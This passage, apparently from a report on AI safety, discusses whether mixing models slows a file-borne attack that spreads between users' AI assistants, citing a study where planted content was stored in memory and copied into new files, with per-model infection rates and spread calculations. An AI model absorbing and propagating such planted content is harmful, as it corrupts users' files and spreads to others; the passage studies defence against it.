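Mixing models might be worthwhile for safety even if it adds little variety, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) shows how much susceptibility can differ. It simulated 36 workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people with their own AI assistants. The assistants could not message each other, but their users exchanged files. The researchers planted harmful content in one file and recorded whether assistants stored it in memory and copied it into new files.

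| Model | Adopted the content after reading it | Assistants infected by the end | Chains that reached a fourth assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 76% |

The differences in adoption grew as the content spread, because models also differed in how often they copied it into new files. Less copying meant that healthy assistants came across fewer infected files.

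Every assistant in a run used the same model, so the study provides only indirect evidence about mixing. The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model, so the adoption rates measure how each model responds to an attack designed for it. In a mixed population, the most important rate is how often a model adopts an attack that arrives from an assistant running a different model, and that rate would probably be lower.

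A rough calculation shows why. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, each one infected early on infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. If half the assistants ran on a model immune to the attack and files circulated at random, each carrier would infect 0.65 to 1.05 others, and most outbreaks would die out. If the second model instead halved the original rate of spread when every assistant used it, an equal mix of the two models would reduce the rate by a quarter, to about 1.0 to 1.6. Most outbreaks would then continue, but more slowly.

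The only direct evidence comes from the paired-chat simulation, where the virus sample did worse in Cowpox's mix of two models and two retrieval encoders. The persuasive messages in *Mind Viruses* also took hold in some models but not others, though each test used one model at a time. Neither result shows how a mixed population would fare against content tuned on all of its models. Such an attack would probably take more effort to develop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that an attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development jobs to meet the researchers' standard, and that they stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost.

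If an attack does work on every model, its rate of spread in a mixed population falls between the rates for the most and least susceptible models. Choosing models only to resist that known attack would then mean running every agent on the least susceptible one, which would reduce variety because all the agents would share that model's habits and blind spots.

Choosing carefully which assistants get which model could reduce this conflict. In the larger simulations, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20 per cent that spread the infection most caused 69 per cent of the infections. The biggest spreaders were the assistants whose files were read by the most others. A designer could give those assistants the most resistant model and vary the models of the rest, which should protect the group better than giving the resistant model to the same number of assistants chosen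 at random.
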